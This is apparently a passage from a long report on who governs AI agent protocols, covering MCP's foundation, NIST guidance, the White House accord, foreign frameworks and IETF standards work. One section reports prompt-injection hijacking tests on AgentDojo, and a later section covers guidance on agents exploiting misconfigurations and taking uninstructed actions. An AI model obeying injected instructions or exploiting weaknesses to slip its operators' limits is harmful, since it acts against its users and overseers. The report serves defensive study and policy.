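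Under the CNCF's formula, the AAIF's gold members would have three seats and its silver members another three. The technical committees differ in a similar way. The PyTorch Foundation's committee includes gold members and someone from each project, and end users and project maintainers elect some of the CNCF committee's members. Bucknall and colleagues found no platinum cap in the other two funds, and the three-year veto appears to be unique to the AAIF.

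The CNCF's charter commits it to neutrality and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. The AAIF's charter has no comparable statement and no policy on conflicts of interest. (MCP's contributor rules do contain a narrow one. A core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group can't share an employer with either side.)

Contributors to the Kubernetes project elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. PyTorch, like MCP, has a benevolent dictator, but a large enough majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove that person, which MCP's core maintainers cannot do.

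Bucknall and colleagues also found that one of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the foundation's technical committee and an MCP core maintainer is co-chair, so MCP's leaders would preside over any attempt by the committee to challenge them. Another MCP core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

The study warns that lead maintainers could use this authority to favour their employer's products, block features that help competitors or refuse inconvenient security measures, and that outsiders could do little about it. It does not claim that anyone has done so.

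The dispute with OX Security over local servers shows how hard it would be to tell whether Anthropic still influences decisions about MCP. One proposed fix would have let clients launch only servers that came with a verified description. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this would have broken the way every existing local server starts, so there was a legitimate engineering reason to refuse. But Anthropic, not the protocol's new owner, answered OX in public in April 2026, four months after donating MCP. This may be because OX had been dealing with Anthropic since before the donation, but it does little to support the claim that MCP has a neutral owner.

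### The case for neutrality and speed

The foundation's supporters argue that competitors will build on a shared protocol only if none of them owns it. In a keynote at the October conference, Manik Surtani, the foundation's co-founder and chief technology officer, said that an open licence makes code available but leaves the founding company in control of trademarks and the roadmap. According to McDaniel's report of the talk, placing a project with a neutral foundation prevents one competitor from suddenly redirecting it.

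The donation did change the first of these. Linux Foundation policies now govern MCP's trademarks, so Anthropic can't decide by itself who may use the name. But Soria Parra wrote the roadmap that the Model Context Protocol blog published in March 2026, and proposals outside its priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

Nalley's main evidence is MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show interactive displays such as dashboards inside a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together and released it in January 2026. Nalley writes that MCP's move to the foundation made their collaboration possible, but Model Context Protocol's index of proposals dates the MCP Apps proposal to November 21, 2025, before the foundation existed. OpenAI had also supported MCP since March 2025, when Anthropic still owned it. The move therefore can't have started the companies' cooperation,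 though it may have made it easier.

Membership figures are better evidence that companies find the arrangement acceptable. Nalley says the 97 companies that joined in February were more than double the number that joined the CNCF in its first six months. Companies might have joined because they trust the foundation, or because they already depend on MCP and want to hear about changes early, and the figures don't show which. Either way, the people agents act for have little representation. Consumer Reports, one of the few members that represent them, is an associate member.

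The argument from speed is stronger, because a few people who talk every two weeks can fix a flaw in months. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may be useful, or even necessary, for making MCP secure. But they found no sign that any of the arrangements are temporary, apart from the startup veto.

### Could the critics leave?

The traditional answer to complaints about an open-source project's leaders is that anyone can copy the project and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. MCP's licence permits this, so unhappy developers could publish their own version at any time, with elected maintainers and stricter access rules.

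They would then need someone to use it. The best-known MCP clients include ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Visual Studio Code, and their makers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Block and Microsoft) all have platinum seats. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that direct competition is probably infeasible, partly because so many potential corporate backers of an alternative already support MCP through the foundation.

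A fork by one of the largest members would be more credible. If Google or Microsoft threatened to move its products to a fork, the lead maintainers would have to take it seriously. The possibility of a fork therefore restrains MCP's leaders somewhat, but it mainly benefits companies that already have a vote. It does little for a small developer and nothing for the Lisbon traveller, who has probably never heard of MCP.

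### Changes since October 2026

On November 11, the Model Context Protocol project announced two releases a year, in March and September, with fixed deadlines for proposals. Release managers now schedule the reviews. There's no sign that the foundation's charter has changed since the study by Bucknall and colleagues.

The Model Context Protocol's revised guidelines make decisions easier to follow. The core maintainers vote on each proposal over seven days, and the sponsor publishes the tally and the reasons. A proposal needs more than half of all eligible votes, which is currently five of eight. Under the previous guidelines, the core maintainers decided at their fortnightly meeting, with no stated threshold.

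Getting a proposal to that vote has become harder for an outsider. A working group now has to agree to sponsor it, whereas before a single maintainer could. The core maintainers can step in, but they generally won't. Under Model Context Protocol's rules for these groups, a group's leader can close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, subject to appeal. Newcomers can't submit directly to the specification's repository until they become project members, which takes at least two months of active participation. Until then, a working group's leader or a sponsor has to submit for them. Group sponsorship does mean that several people examine a proposal before it reaches the core maintainers, and that its author no longer depends on interesting one busy maintainer.

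The lead maintainers keep their veto and their lifetime posts. The first release under the new schedule is due on March 30, 2027.

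## Governments enter in 2026: NIST and its counterparts abroad

Governments have no vote on what goes into MCP, but they buy a great deal of software and supervise banks and other organisations that are starting to use agents. In 2026 the US agency NIST opened several projects on agents' identity and permissions, and authorities elsewhere published guidance.

### How voluntary guidance gains force

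NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, can't fine a company, ban a product or order anyone to adopt a protocol. On its page *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards.

NIST's guidance becomes binding when somebody else requires it. The best example is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies must apply to their own systems. Cloud companies that want to sell to those agencies must meet controls taken from it, and the same text may then appear in a private company's customer contracts or regulatory examinations. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions to engage early with NIST's work on agents, before the resulting standards "influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions". Law firms earn money from such advice, but NIST guidance has an established history of becoming mandatory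 in this way. The requirements can also stop at the government's own systems, as they did with the DNSSEC order.

### The hijacking experiment of January 2025

A year before NIST asked the public about agents, its AI Safety Institute tested what happens when an agent takes instructions from the wrong person. The institute published the results in January 2025 in a blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Hijacking here means a successful prompt injection against an agent, for example through an email the agent reads while working.

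The institute used AgentDojo, an open-source test that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. Each trial pairs a legitimate task from the user with a harmful one hidden in the data. The strongest attack already known succeeded in 11% of trials against an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks using a sample of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Across five harmful goals, the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% when the attacker could try 25 times.

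The 81% comes from tests of one model, now long superseded, in simulated accounts, so it is not an estimate of how often real agents get hijacked. The jump from 11% is more informative, because it shows that a good score against known attacks can be a poor predictor of how an agent will handle new ones.

Later tests support the same conclusion, although they used different tasks and their figures aren't comparable. In September 2025 NIST reported that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading US models. In a public competition that NIST later helped run, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model.

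In the 2025 experiment, the agent already had access to the tools the attacker wanted it to use. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, but better authentication would not have helped, because the right agent was making the request.

### What the concept paper asks

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, issued a request for information on agent security in January 2026. It asked about threats and defences, including ways to limit and monitor what a deployed agent can access. Responses were due on March 9. One, the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), came from a group that studies threats to AI identity systems.

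The second request, which dealt directly with permissions, came on February 5 from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems out of commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a project for agents and asked for comments by April 2. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is that an agent should be an identifiable entity in a company's systems rather than anonymous automation running on shared credentials.

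Most of the paper's substance is in its questions, which include these:

- Should an agent's identity details be permanent, or should they last only as long as a task?
- How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys?
- How can it apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do?
- If an agent combines data from several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
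- How can an agent prove its authority for a particular action, and how might it convey what it intends?
- How can a log tie the action back to a person's approval in a way that nobody can later deny or alter?

The third and fourth questions are especially hard. The third is the problem of the Lisbon agent that discovers at two in the morning that it needs a loyalty account. The fourth is hard because checking each request separately will not reveal that ten harmless documents add up to a confidential one. Catching that would take an aggregate limit, which caps the combined effect of individually permitted actions.

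Booth and colleagues have firmer views about which technology to use. They were considering OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, OpenID Connect and MCP, along with SPIFFE (which gives running software a cryptographic identity), SCIM (which creates and removes accounts across systems) and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC, a standard for writing detailed access policies). They also invited other suggestions. NGAC, which NIST's own researchers helped to develop, is the only one on the list that they describe as having features that make it "suitable for agentic systems".

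MCP's place on the list shows how a de facto standard can gain official standing. The protocol was just over fourteen months old and no formal standards body had approved it, yet a government laboratory planned to build with it. If purchasing rules later cite the project's guide, vendors may have to support a protocol whose lead maintainers can veto changes.

The proposed project covers only agents inside an organisation. Its three possible uses are helping staff with everyday tasks, analysing security data, and developing software. Booth and colleagues leave out "external agents from untrusted sources" for now, but say later work could look at public-facing or individual agents. The project would therefore cover an employee's calendar assistant but not the Lisbon traveller's agent, which arrives at the airline's website from outside. It makes sense to start where one organisation controls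 both the agent and the data, but a shared standard matters most between parties that don't know each other, because a single organisation can manage with private rules if it has to.

### An initiative with three pillars

On February 17, CAISI put this work under a common heading. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

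1. Industry-led standards. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also promotes US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Open-source protocols. NIST tries to identify and reduce barriers to protocols that work together. The National Science Foundation, a research funder, pays for work on the security of open-source projects.
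3. Research. NIST studies how agents authenticate themselves and tests how secure they are.

The pillars do not include NIST writing its own protocol. In the announcement, NIST says it wants agents to work together across the digital world and also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". These aims may conflict, and a Chinese or European engineer could reasonably ask which comes first when an international committee has to choose between two designs.

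In the initiative, NIST also treats security largely as a way to get people to use agents. It warned that without confidence in agents' reliability, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption", and it planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what was holding back AI in particular sectors. This goal gives NIST a reason to favour permissions that companies will find easy to adopt. Companies are more likely to use easy rules, just as HTTPS spread once certificates were free, but those rules may leave out restrictions that would slow an agent down.

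### Old mistakes, repeated faster

By late August NIST had read the comments on the concept paper. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who helped write the paper, drew on the comments for *Back to the Future*, a NIST article about how companies were deploying agents. They found companies repeating bad habits that have caused problems in login systems for decades.

People let agents impersonate them by sharing passwords, and developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs. Agents that run on an employee's laptop often inherit all of the employee's permissions. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, and narrow permissions that expire soon. They argue that existing standards already make much of this possible.

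They are less confident about consumers. A shop has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and if the customer has shared a password, it may not know an agent is there. Amazon makes a similar complaint about Perplexity. They write that FIDO's work on credentials for agents is still at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path".

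The article also warns companies against relying too heavily on human approval, because users may start to click "allow" by reflex, as South expected. An MCP feature lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information partway through a job. This helps clarify requests, but an agent could also use it to obtain a password and then impersonate the user. MCP's rules warn against using the feature for sensitive information. Some AI companies are trying "flight plans", in which the user approves a series of actions at the start. A plan would reduce the number of prompts, but it would have to be fairly specific for the user's approval to mean much.

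Several readers who commented on the article thought identity was the easier part. One wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does" with them. Another pointed out that an agent can switch tools or delegate to another agent after the original approval, so the job can drift from what the user wanted even though each authorization is valid. A commenter from Atsign, which makes identity software, doubted that guidance would change habits people adopted because they were the fastest way to get an agent working. Some of these readers had products to promote. Still, Fisher and Galluzzo partly concede the first commenter's point when they write that even a strictly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials.

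### What NIST had finished by late 2026

| Work | State |
|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | Closed in March 2026 |
| Concept paper on agent identity | Comments summarised and published |
| NCCoE demonstration project | Planned, with a project description still to come |
| Control overlays for single-agent and multi-agent systems | Proposed |
| General guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since September 15, 2026 |
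| Articles on agent identity | Two published, in August and October |

The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk he was due to give at a conference on November 10. He still called the demonstration project "planned", and its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". The centre has replaced fixed comment periods with rolling feedback and intends to release material in pieces. One piece, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), came out on October 27 and continued the series that Fisher and Galluzzo had begun.

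Nine months after the concept paper, NIST had not built the example system or written the guide. It was consulting hundreds of organisations about a whole field, so it could not be expected to match the four months that MCP's maintainers needed for one small rule. But companies that had to choose a design in 2026 could not wait for NIST to finish.

The control overlays could matter more than the guide. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, adapted from a standard baseline. For example, SP 800-53 already has a control for least privilege, and an overlay could state what an auditor should look for when the user is an agent that picks its own tools. Federal agencies already work from SP 800-53, so an overlay would fit into checks they have to make anyway.

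NIST (2025) announced the overlay project on August 14. More than a year later, it still listed the single-agent and multi-agent versions among its "proposed use cases". It had published an annotated outline for predictive AI, which estimates things such as credit risk, but that outline doesn't settle what an agent may do.

The token guidelines are the only finished technical document in the table. NIST (2026) says they should help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Agents benefit too, because a stolen token is as useful to a thief whether it came from an agent or an ordinary program. The guidelines don't settle how much authority an agent's token should carry.

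The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that agencies did not yet have a unified system for establishing AI agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the administration's name for all AI. As Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026), an executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term, which is why NIST's recent pages refer to "SI agents".

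The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

These commitments cover how six companies supervise themselves. The accord is not a permission standard for agents in general, because it doesn't specify which token a calendar company should accept or how a bank should check a spending limit. Its minimum standards could still affect what agents may do inside those six companies, which use many agents to work on their own code and research.

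Guidance from October suggests what such controls might contain. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a joint document by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the three agencies say it may also suit those who deploy them. They recommend these limits, among others:

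- access only to the information, systems and tools that the task requires
- communication between agents only through intended channels
- network connections only to a list of approved addresses where possible, through a gateway that someone monitors
- a way to block or terminate an agent quickly

The agencies also tell companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption is much less trusting than OAuth's, which is that a registered program will mostly do what its developer intended.

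They define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. An unauthorized financial transaction can qualify. Actions caused by prompt injection count as "instructed" because an attacker instructed them, so the hijackings in the 2025 experiment would fall outside the definition. The distinction is useful for investigating why an agent misbehaved, but it matters less for setting permissions, since a spending limit should stop the payment in either case.

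These practices are voluntary, and none comes with a credential format. Nothing in the document ties it to the accord, but it recommends working with independent auditors, and auditors hired under the accord will need criteria to audit against.

### Rules and frameworks abroad

CISA and allied cyber agencies have also issued joint guidance. According to Enterprise Security Tech, the agencies want organisations to treat every agent as a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges and to keep verifying it. In one of their scenarios, a compromised agent approves payments or changes contracts while its audit log entries look legitimate. Their advice is close to Fisher and Galluzzo's and also leaves the choice of protocol to the reader.

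The European Union has the strongest legal power of the authorities compared here. Its AI Act is binding law, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The Act adjusts these duties to the system's autonomy and risk, and separately requires automatic logs. An agent that screens job applicants would probably fall under these rules, but one that books flights generally would not, because the high-risk category depends on a system's purpose rather than how independently it acts.

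Article 14 specifies what a person must be able to do, but not how an agent should prove that the person approved a payment. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply technical detail. A company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, so an engineering choice written into a standard could become the safest way to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for writing them. In November 2025 the European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the high-risk duties, which the Act had scheduled for August 2026. The standards will have to cover everything from medical software to exam grading, which leaves limited room for details of how agents delegate to one another.

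ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also covers how an organisation should manage AI rather than whether an individual request should be allowed. It calls for policies, assigned responsibilities and risk assessments, and an auditor can certify a company against it. The certificate shows that the company has a process for deciding what its agents may do, but two certified companies can reach opposite decisions. The ITU has only begun its work on agents, and its recommendations become compulsory only where a government writes them into national law.

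The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's industry ministry, helps write standards and tests companies' products against them. It has extended its "Trusted AI" assessments to agents. A vendor that wants a good grade has a reason to follow CAICT's criteria, much as an American vendor may follow NIST's to win a federal contract. But a grade describes a product as a whole, so another company's server can't use it to check, at the moment of a request, what a particular agent may do for a particular user.

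Singapore's guidance deals with permissions most directly. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, three months after the Cyber Security Agency issued a separate security addendum. The framework tells organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before they deploy it, to give the agent an identity linked to someone accountable, and to keep its permissions within those of the person it acts for. It also calls for human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action.

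A developer could turn much of that into a working policy. The Lisbon agent could search for flights freely, would have no more access to the calendar than its owner has, and would stop before buying a nonrefundable ticket. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't specify a format for permissions, so the airline would still have no standard way to know that the traveller had set those limits.

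## The IETF and the OpenID Foundation face dozens of proposals, 2026

Government guidance on agents does not specify technical formats, such as a credential showing an airline what a traveller has allowed an agent to do. Such formats usually come from the IETF and the OpenID Foundation, whose existing standards, OAuth and OpenID Connect, already handle many of the web's logins. In 2026 engineers proposed extensions and replacements for agents faster than the IETF's participants could read them.

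### What the OpenID Foundation found missing

South began work on the foundation's October 2025 paper on agent identity six months before it was published, with the foundation's community group on AI and Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative. Besides impersonation and the flood of consent requests, the paper describes recursive delegation, where an agent passes work to a second agent, which passes it to a third, with no clear mechanism for reducing the authority at each step. Agents that serve a team are another gap, because OAuth deals with one user at a time and the people in a shared chat channel may have different permissions. An agent that operates a browser by looking at the screen and clicking bypasses the usual token checks. An MCP server often has to log in to another service to do what an agent asks, and developers mostly handled these logins in their own ways.

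South also warned that vendors might each build their own identity system for agents. Developers would then need a separate integration for every vendor, and each system would have its own security weaknesses, which are reasons to want a shared standard soon.

The foundation can write such standards itself. Its dues-paying members, both companies and individuals, vote on whether to approve a finished specification, and non-members can help write one if they sign an intellectual property agreement. The IETF, by contrast, has no members and works by rough consensus. Many of the foundation's specifications are profiles, which narrow the options in an existing standard. South recommends profiles for agents inside companies and points to IPSIE, the foundation's working group on secure enterprise logins.

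### Thirty-two drafts in six months

The IETF's discussions about agents started informally, with a side meeting that Jonathan Rosenberg and another participant held in Montreal in November 2025. The IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) links to a trial charter for a possible working group. On March 18, 2026, a session called CATALIST met to summarize work inside and outside the IETF and identify what the IETF could take on (Internet Society, *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*). It did not try to form a group. The next day about 100 people, most of them online, attended a side meeting on agent security, where speakers presented a gap analysis of current standards (*Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting*).

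On June 1, George Fletcher, a co-author of South's paper, told the OAuth working group that there was too much material on agents and delegation for one person to read. Fletcher had collected more than 70 links and asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to find and evaluate the relevant Internet-Drafts. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026).

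The proposals fell into five categories: delegation mechanics, agent identity, discovery and transport, audit and compliance, and a mixed group of related proposals. Seven drafts dealt with delegation, and Fletcher asked whether their authors could combine them or whether it was too early. Several proposals shared the acronym AIP.

The figure of 32 is rough because it depends on which drafts an AI model classified as relevant. Fletcher still found the drafts too much to process after they were sorted. Some may not have been worth the effort. After the March meeting, Fletcher agreed to review one, found that it had no substance, and asked how many of the others were AI-generated.

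Hannes Tschofenig and Rifaat Shekh-Yusef chair the group. Shekh-Yusef said that documents the group had already adopted would come first. For a new document, he wanted to see mailing list discussion of that specific document and people who intended to implement and deploy it. Dick Hardt, the editor of OAuth 2.0, suggested that authors should also define the problem and explain why no other approach would solve it.

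Paul Carleton, a core maintainer of MCP, pointed to that project's published priorities and its rule that every proposal needs a sponsor. Shekh-Yusef's tests are less strict, and an author without a sponsor can still win support on the list. But they favour authors who already have a product they can try their design in.

Fletcher also worried that too few people would do the work. Following the whole subject meant taking part in about six working groups, and a broader charter would achieve little if "the same three people" did everything. One suggestion was to hold more online meetings between the IETF's main gatherings. Flanagan (2026) reported in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group held a series of these in September and scheduled more for October. She cautioned that the proposals discussed were at very different stages and that discussing a proposal did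 not mean accepting it.

### OAuth's new charter and a proposal that went elsewhere

In May the IESG, the IETF's steering group, circulated a draft of a new charter for the OAuth group, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* (2026). Its "Complex Delegation" item covers ways to authorize automated agents that work for users, including agents that act across several organisations, so it would give the group a mandate to fill the gap South identified in recursive delegation. The draft sets dated milestones for a digital credential format, OAuth 2.1 and a specification called Transaction Tokens, none of which is specific to agents.

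Participants disagreed about how much of OAuth could stay. Pieter Kasselman distinguished quick fixes for existing OAuth systems from replacing the infrastructure, which could take nearly a decade. Hardt thought OAuth lacked the right foundation for agents. He was promoting a new protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments and four more on the way. Shekh-Yusef was willing to discuss AAuth in the OAuth group first and decide later whether it needed its own group.

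By December AAuth had become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, according to Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* An author can thus take a design to a second standards body while the first is still deciding. (Rosenberg and Pat White have an unrelated proposal, also called AAuth, that would extend OAuth.)

### Discovery gets a working group

About 1,900 people took part in the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, the most since December 2000, according to the plenary minutes. At two birds-of-a-feather (BoF) sessions there, supporters hoped to form working groups on agents.

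The first, on July 21, was about DAWN (Discovery of Agents With Names), which concerns how a program finds an agent before dealing with it. The minutes from the IETF (2026) record a good deal of doubt. Eric Rescorla thought discovery across the whole internet was implausible and wanted to ask first whether the IETF should do anything. Usama Sardar objected to leaving trust out of scope, since some of the agents discovered might be malicious. Éric Vyncke, the responsible area director, insisted on a narrow scope so that the group could finish something. He ended the session unsure whether it would lead to a working group, but more optimistic than before.

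In late August the IESG voted on whether a draft charter was ready for outside review. The ballot record, also titled *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), shows that Roman Danyliw blocked the draft. The draft required the group to "consider" protecting its messages against eavesdropping and tampering, and Danyliw asked whether the group could therefore ignore both. He also asked what counted as the "minimum discovery information" the group would standardize.

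The final charter, the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), which the IESG approved in October, is firmer than the earlier version. The group's work must now protect all discovery information against tampering, but the charter no longer promises to keep that information confidential. It gives examples of the minimum information, such as an agent's type and how to reach it, and limits discovery to local networks, single organisations and parties that already trust each other.

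Identity management and most trust questions are outside DAWN's scope. In the Lisbon example, its protocol could help the traveller's agent find an agent at an airline it already deals with and confirm that nobody altered the listing in transit, but it would not help the airline find out what the traveller had allowed the agent to do.

### Agentproto wins support but not for its scope

On July 23 a second BoF, called agentproto, considered how agents communicate. The IETF scheduled it after a year of "competing, overlapping protocols" that included MCP and A2A. The proponents wanted to standardize a session layer, which would keep a long job together across several companies and kinds of media. In one of their examples, a business traveller says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" and the instruction has to reach the right agents. They also proposed a framework to describe how other groups'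 work fits around the session.

The chairs polled the room by a show of hands. The results below come from the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft that co-chair Orie Steele compiled with Claude from human notes, the chat log and the slides.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
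| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees supported forming a group much more than they supported this plan. Many more people offered to write or review drafts than to implement the result, which is a bad sign by Shekh-Yusef's test. But the chairs added the implementation question during the session, and far fewer people answered it. Forty-two people also offered to implement the protocol, which is quite a lot for one that doesn't exist yet.

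Participants wanted to change the scope in incompatible ways. Ted Hardie suggested starting with the framework and redefining the group's task as passing context between parties. Stephen Farrell wanted to drop the framework and wait for someone else to produce a proof of concept. He worried about the authorization information that would accumulate as agents passed a job along, because nobody had shown how to handle it safely.

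Santosh Pallagatti asked why the developers of MCP and A2A would rebuild sessions and context on a new IETF layer when their protocols already managed both at scale. The proponents had written in their request, the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols*, that several of them were working closely with such open-source projects, and someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter. Still, five days after the BoF, MCP's developers released the version that removed the protocol's sessions.

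The polls were not binding, and the chairs took the charter back to the mailing list. DAWN's October charter mentions agentproto as an example of a group to coordinate with, but that doesn't establish that the IESG had chartered agentproto. The similarly named "atp" session on the IETF's November agenda was for a group that works on Authenticated Transfer, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky, not for a successor to agentproto. The IETF's *WG Review* (2026) shows that the Authenticated Transfer group was already up for approval in February.

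### Identity goes to WIMSE

The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with workload identity, the identity of a running piece of software rather than a person. In June, Fletcher asked whether the OAuth group could leave agent identity to WIMSE "and be done". WIMSE has since taken up AIMS, a model that mostly describes how existing standards could fit together for agents.

AIMS began as an individual proposal, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. On August 28 Charles Eckel, an area director, wrote in the DAWN ballot that WIMSE was "mid-adoption" of it. By December its name was draft-ietf-wimse-aims, so the working group had adopted it and now decides what goes into it. Of the agent proposals in this account, AIMS has advanced furthest at the IETF, but it is still an Internet-Draft and may change substantially.

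Identity turned out to overlap with OAuth. The two groups met jointly in San Francisco in November, and *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a discussion about OAuth's client identifiers. Engineers have often been vague about whether such an identifier refers to a program or to one running copy of it. This rarely matters for a photo-printing service. But if an agent creates a subagent to search for hotels, the hotel's server may need to distinguish the two, and it can't do that with an identifier shared by every copy of the program.

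### Audit has no settled home

In May Mirja Kühlewind and Henk Birkholz proposed a working group called AUDIT to define shared formats for audit trails, which would let someone reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. They distinguished an agent's interactions with its user, such as prompts and approvals, from its interactions with other systems, such as tool calls and delegation to another agent. An investigator needs to connect the two. If an agent booked the wrong flight, the investigator would have to find the traveller's instruction and trace it through every agent and company that acted on it, even if the agent's permissions changed along the way.

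The proposal overlaps with the work of several existing groups. The OAuth and WIMSE groups define the tokens and identities that the records would contain, and Kühlewind and Birkholz expected to depend on OAuth's work on delegation. At the June meeting, Fletcher called audit a gap and asked whether the OAuth group should leave it to someone else. He also mentioned a possible BoF on the subject, which Shekh-Yusef had not heard about.

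In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a BoF for the Vienna meeting, but the IETF declined the request on July 6. The session took place in San Francisco in November instead. The agenda covered the difference between logging and auditing, consumer and company uses, and a draft charter. DAWN took three months to go from its BoF to an approved charter, so even a well-received session in November would probably not have produced an audit group by early December.

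Privacy makes audit trails harder to design. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A complete audit trail would hold all of that in one place. She points out that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, and worries that shared identifiers could let companies combine records of a person's activities across many sites. The designers of an audit format therefore have to decide who may combine the records, which is not the main purpose of either OAuth or WIMSE.

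A dispute over what an agent did may start months after its credentials expire and its sessions end, and someone then has to find the person or company responsible. Naveed Ihsanullah raised this problem at both BoFs in Vienna. He asked the DAWN session whether the group would handle identity and accountability itself or rely on others, and the charter later excluded identity management. At agentproto he asked whether the planned gap analysis would include long-term ownership of agents. Pamela Dingle asked the same session to consider revocation, because a session is easy to start but can be hard to withdraw, especially if the agent is no longer reachable.

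This is how the IETF had divided the main questions by early December 2026:

| Question | Where it went | State |
|---|---|---|
| How does a program find an agent? | DAWN | Working group with an approved charter |
| Which piece of software is this? | WIMSE | AIMS adopted as a working group draft |
| What may the agent do, and what may it pass on? | OAuth | Item in the draft charter from May; competing proposals |
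| How does a long job stay together across companies? | agentproto | Support for a group in July, but not for its scope |
| What happened, and on whose authority? | AUDIT | BoF held in November |
| Who answers for the agent after its credentials expire? | No clear home | Raised at two BoFs |

### Is slow sorting worth it?

Standards bodies have good reasons to be slow here. An approved standard can stay in use for decades, and in June Fletcher was still asking how many of the 32 drafts anyone had deployed. DAWN's charter improved between August and October because someone could delay it and ask what its words meant. Early adoption can cause problems too, as when Facebook kept running an outdated draft of OAuth 2.0. Farrell's objection seems especially strong for delegation, where a flawed format could spread to thousands of services before anyone found the flaw.

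Grace Rachmany, another participant in the agentproto session, suggested that what the proponents called fragmentation might be early experimentation. If so, the IETF can let companies try things, then standardize what works. MCP already helps the IETF do this by giving OAuth extensions a large-scale test before they are finished.

But companies already using agents have to choose something, and many will choose whatever their main vendor offers, leading to the fragmentation South warned about. Each month of delay also adds to the systems that a later standard would have to replace. Rachmany raised a related concern, asking how quickly the IETF could change course if it picked the wrong framework.

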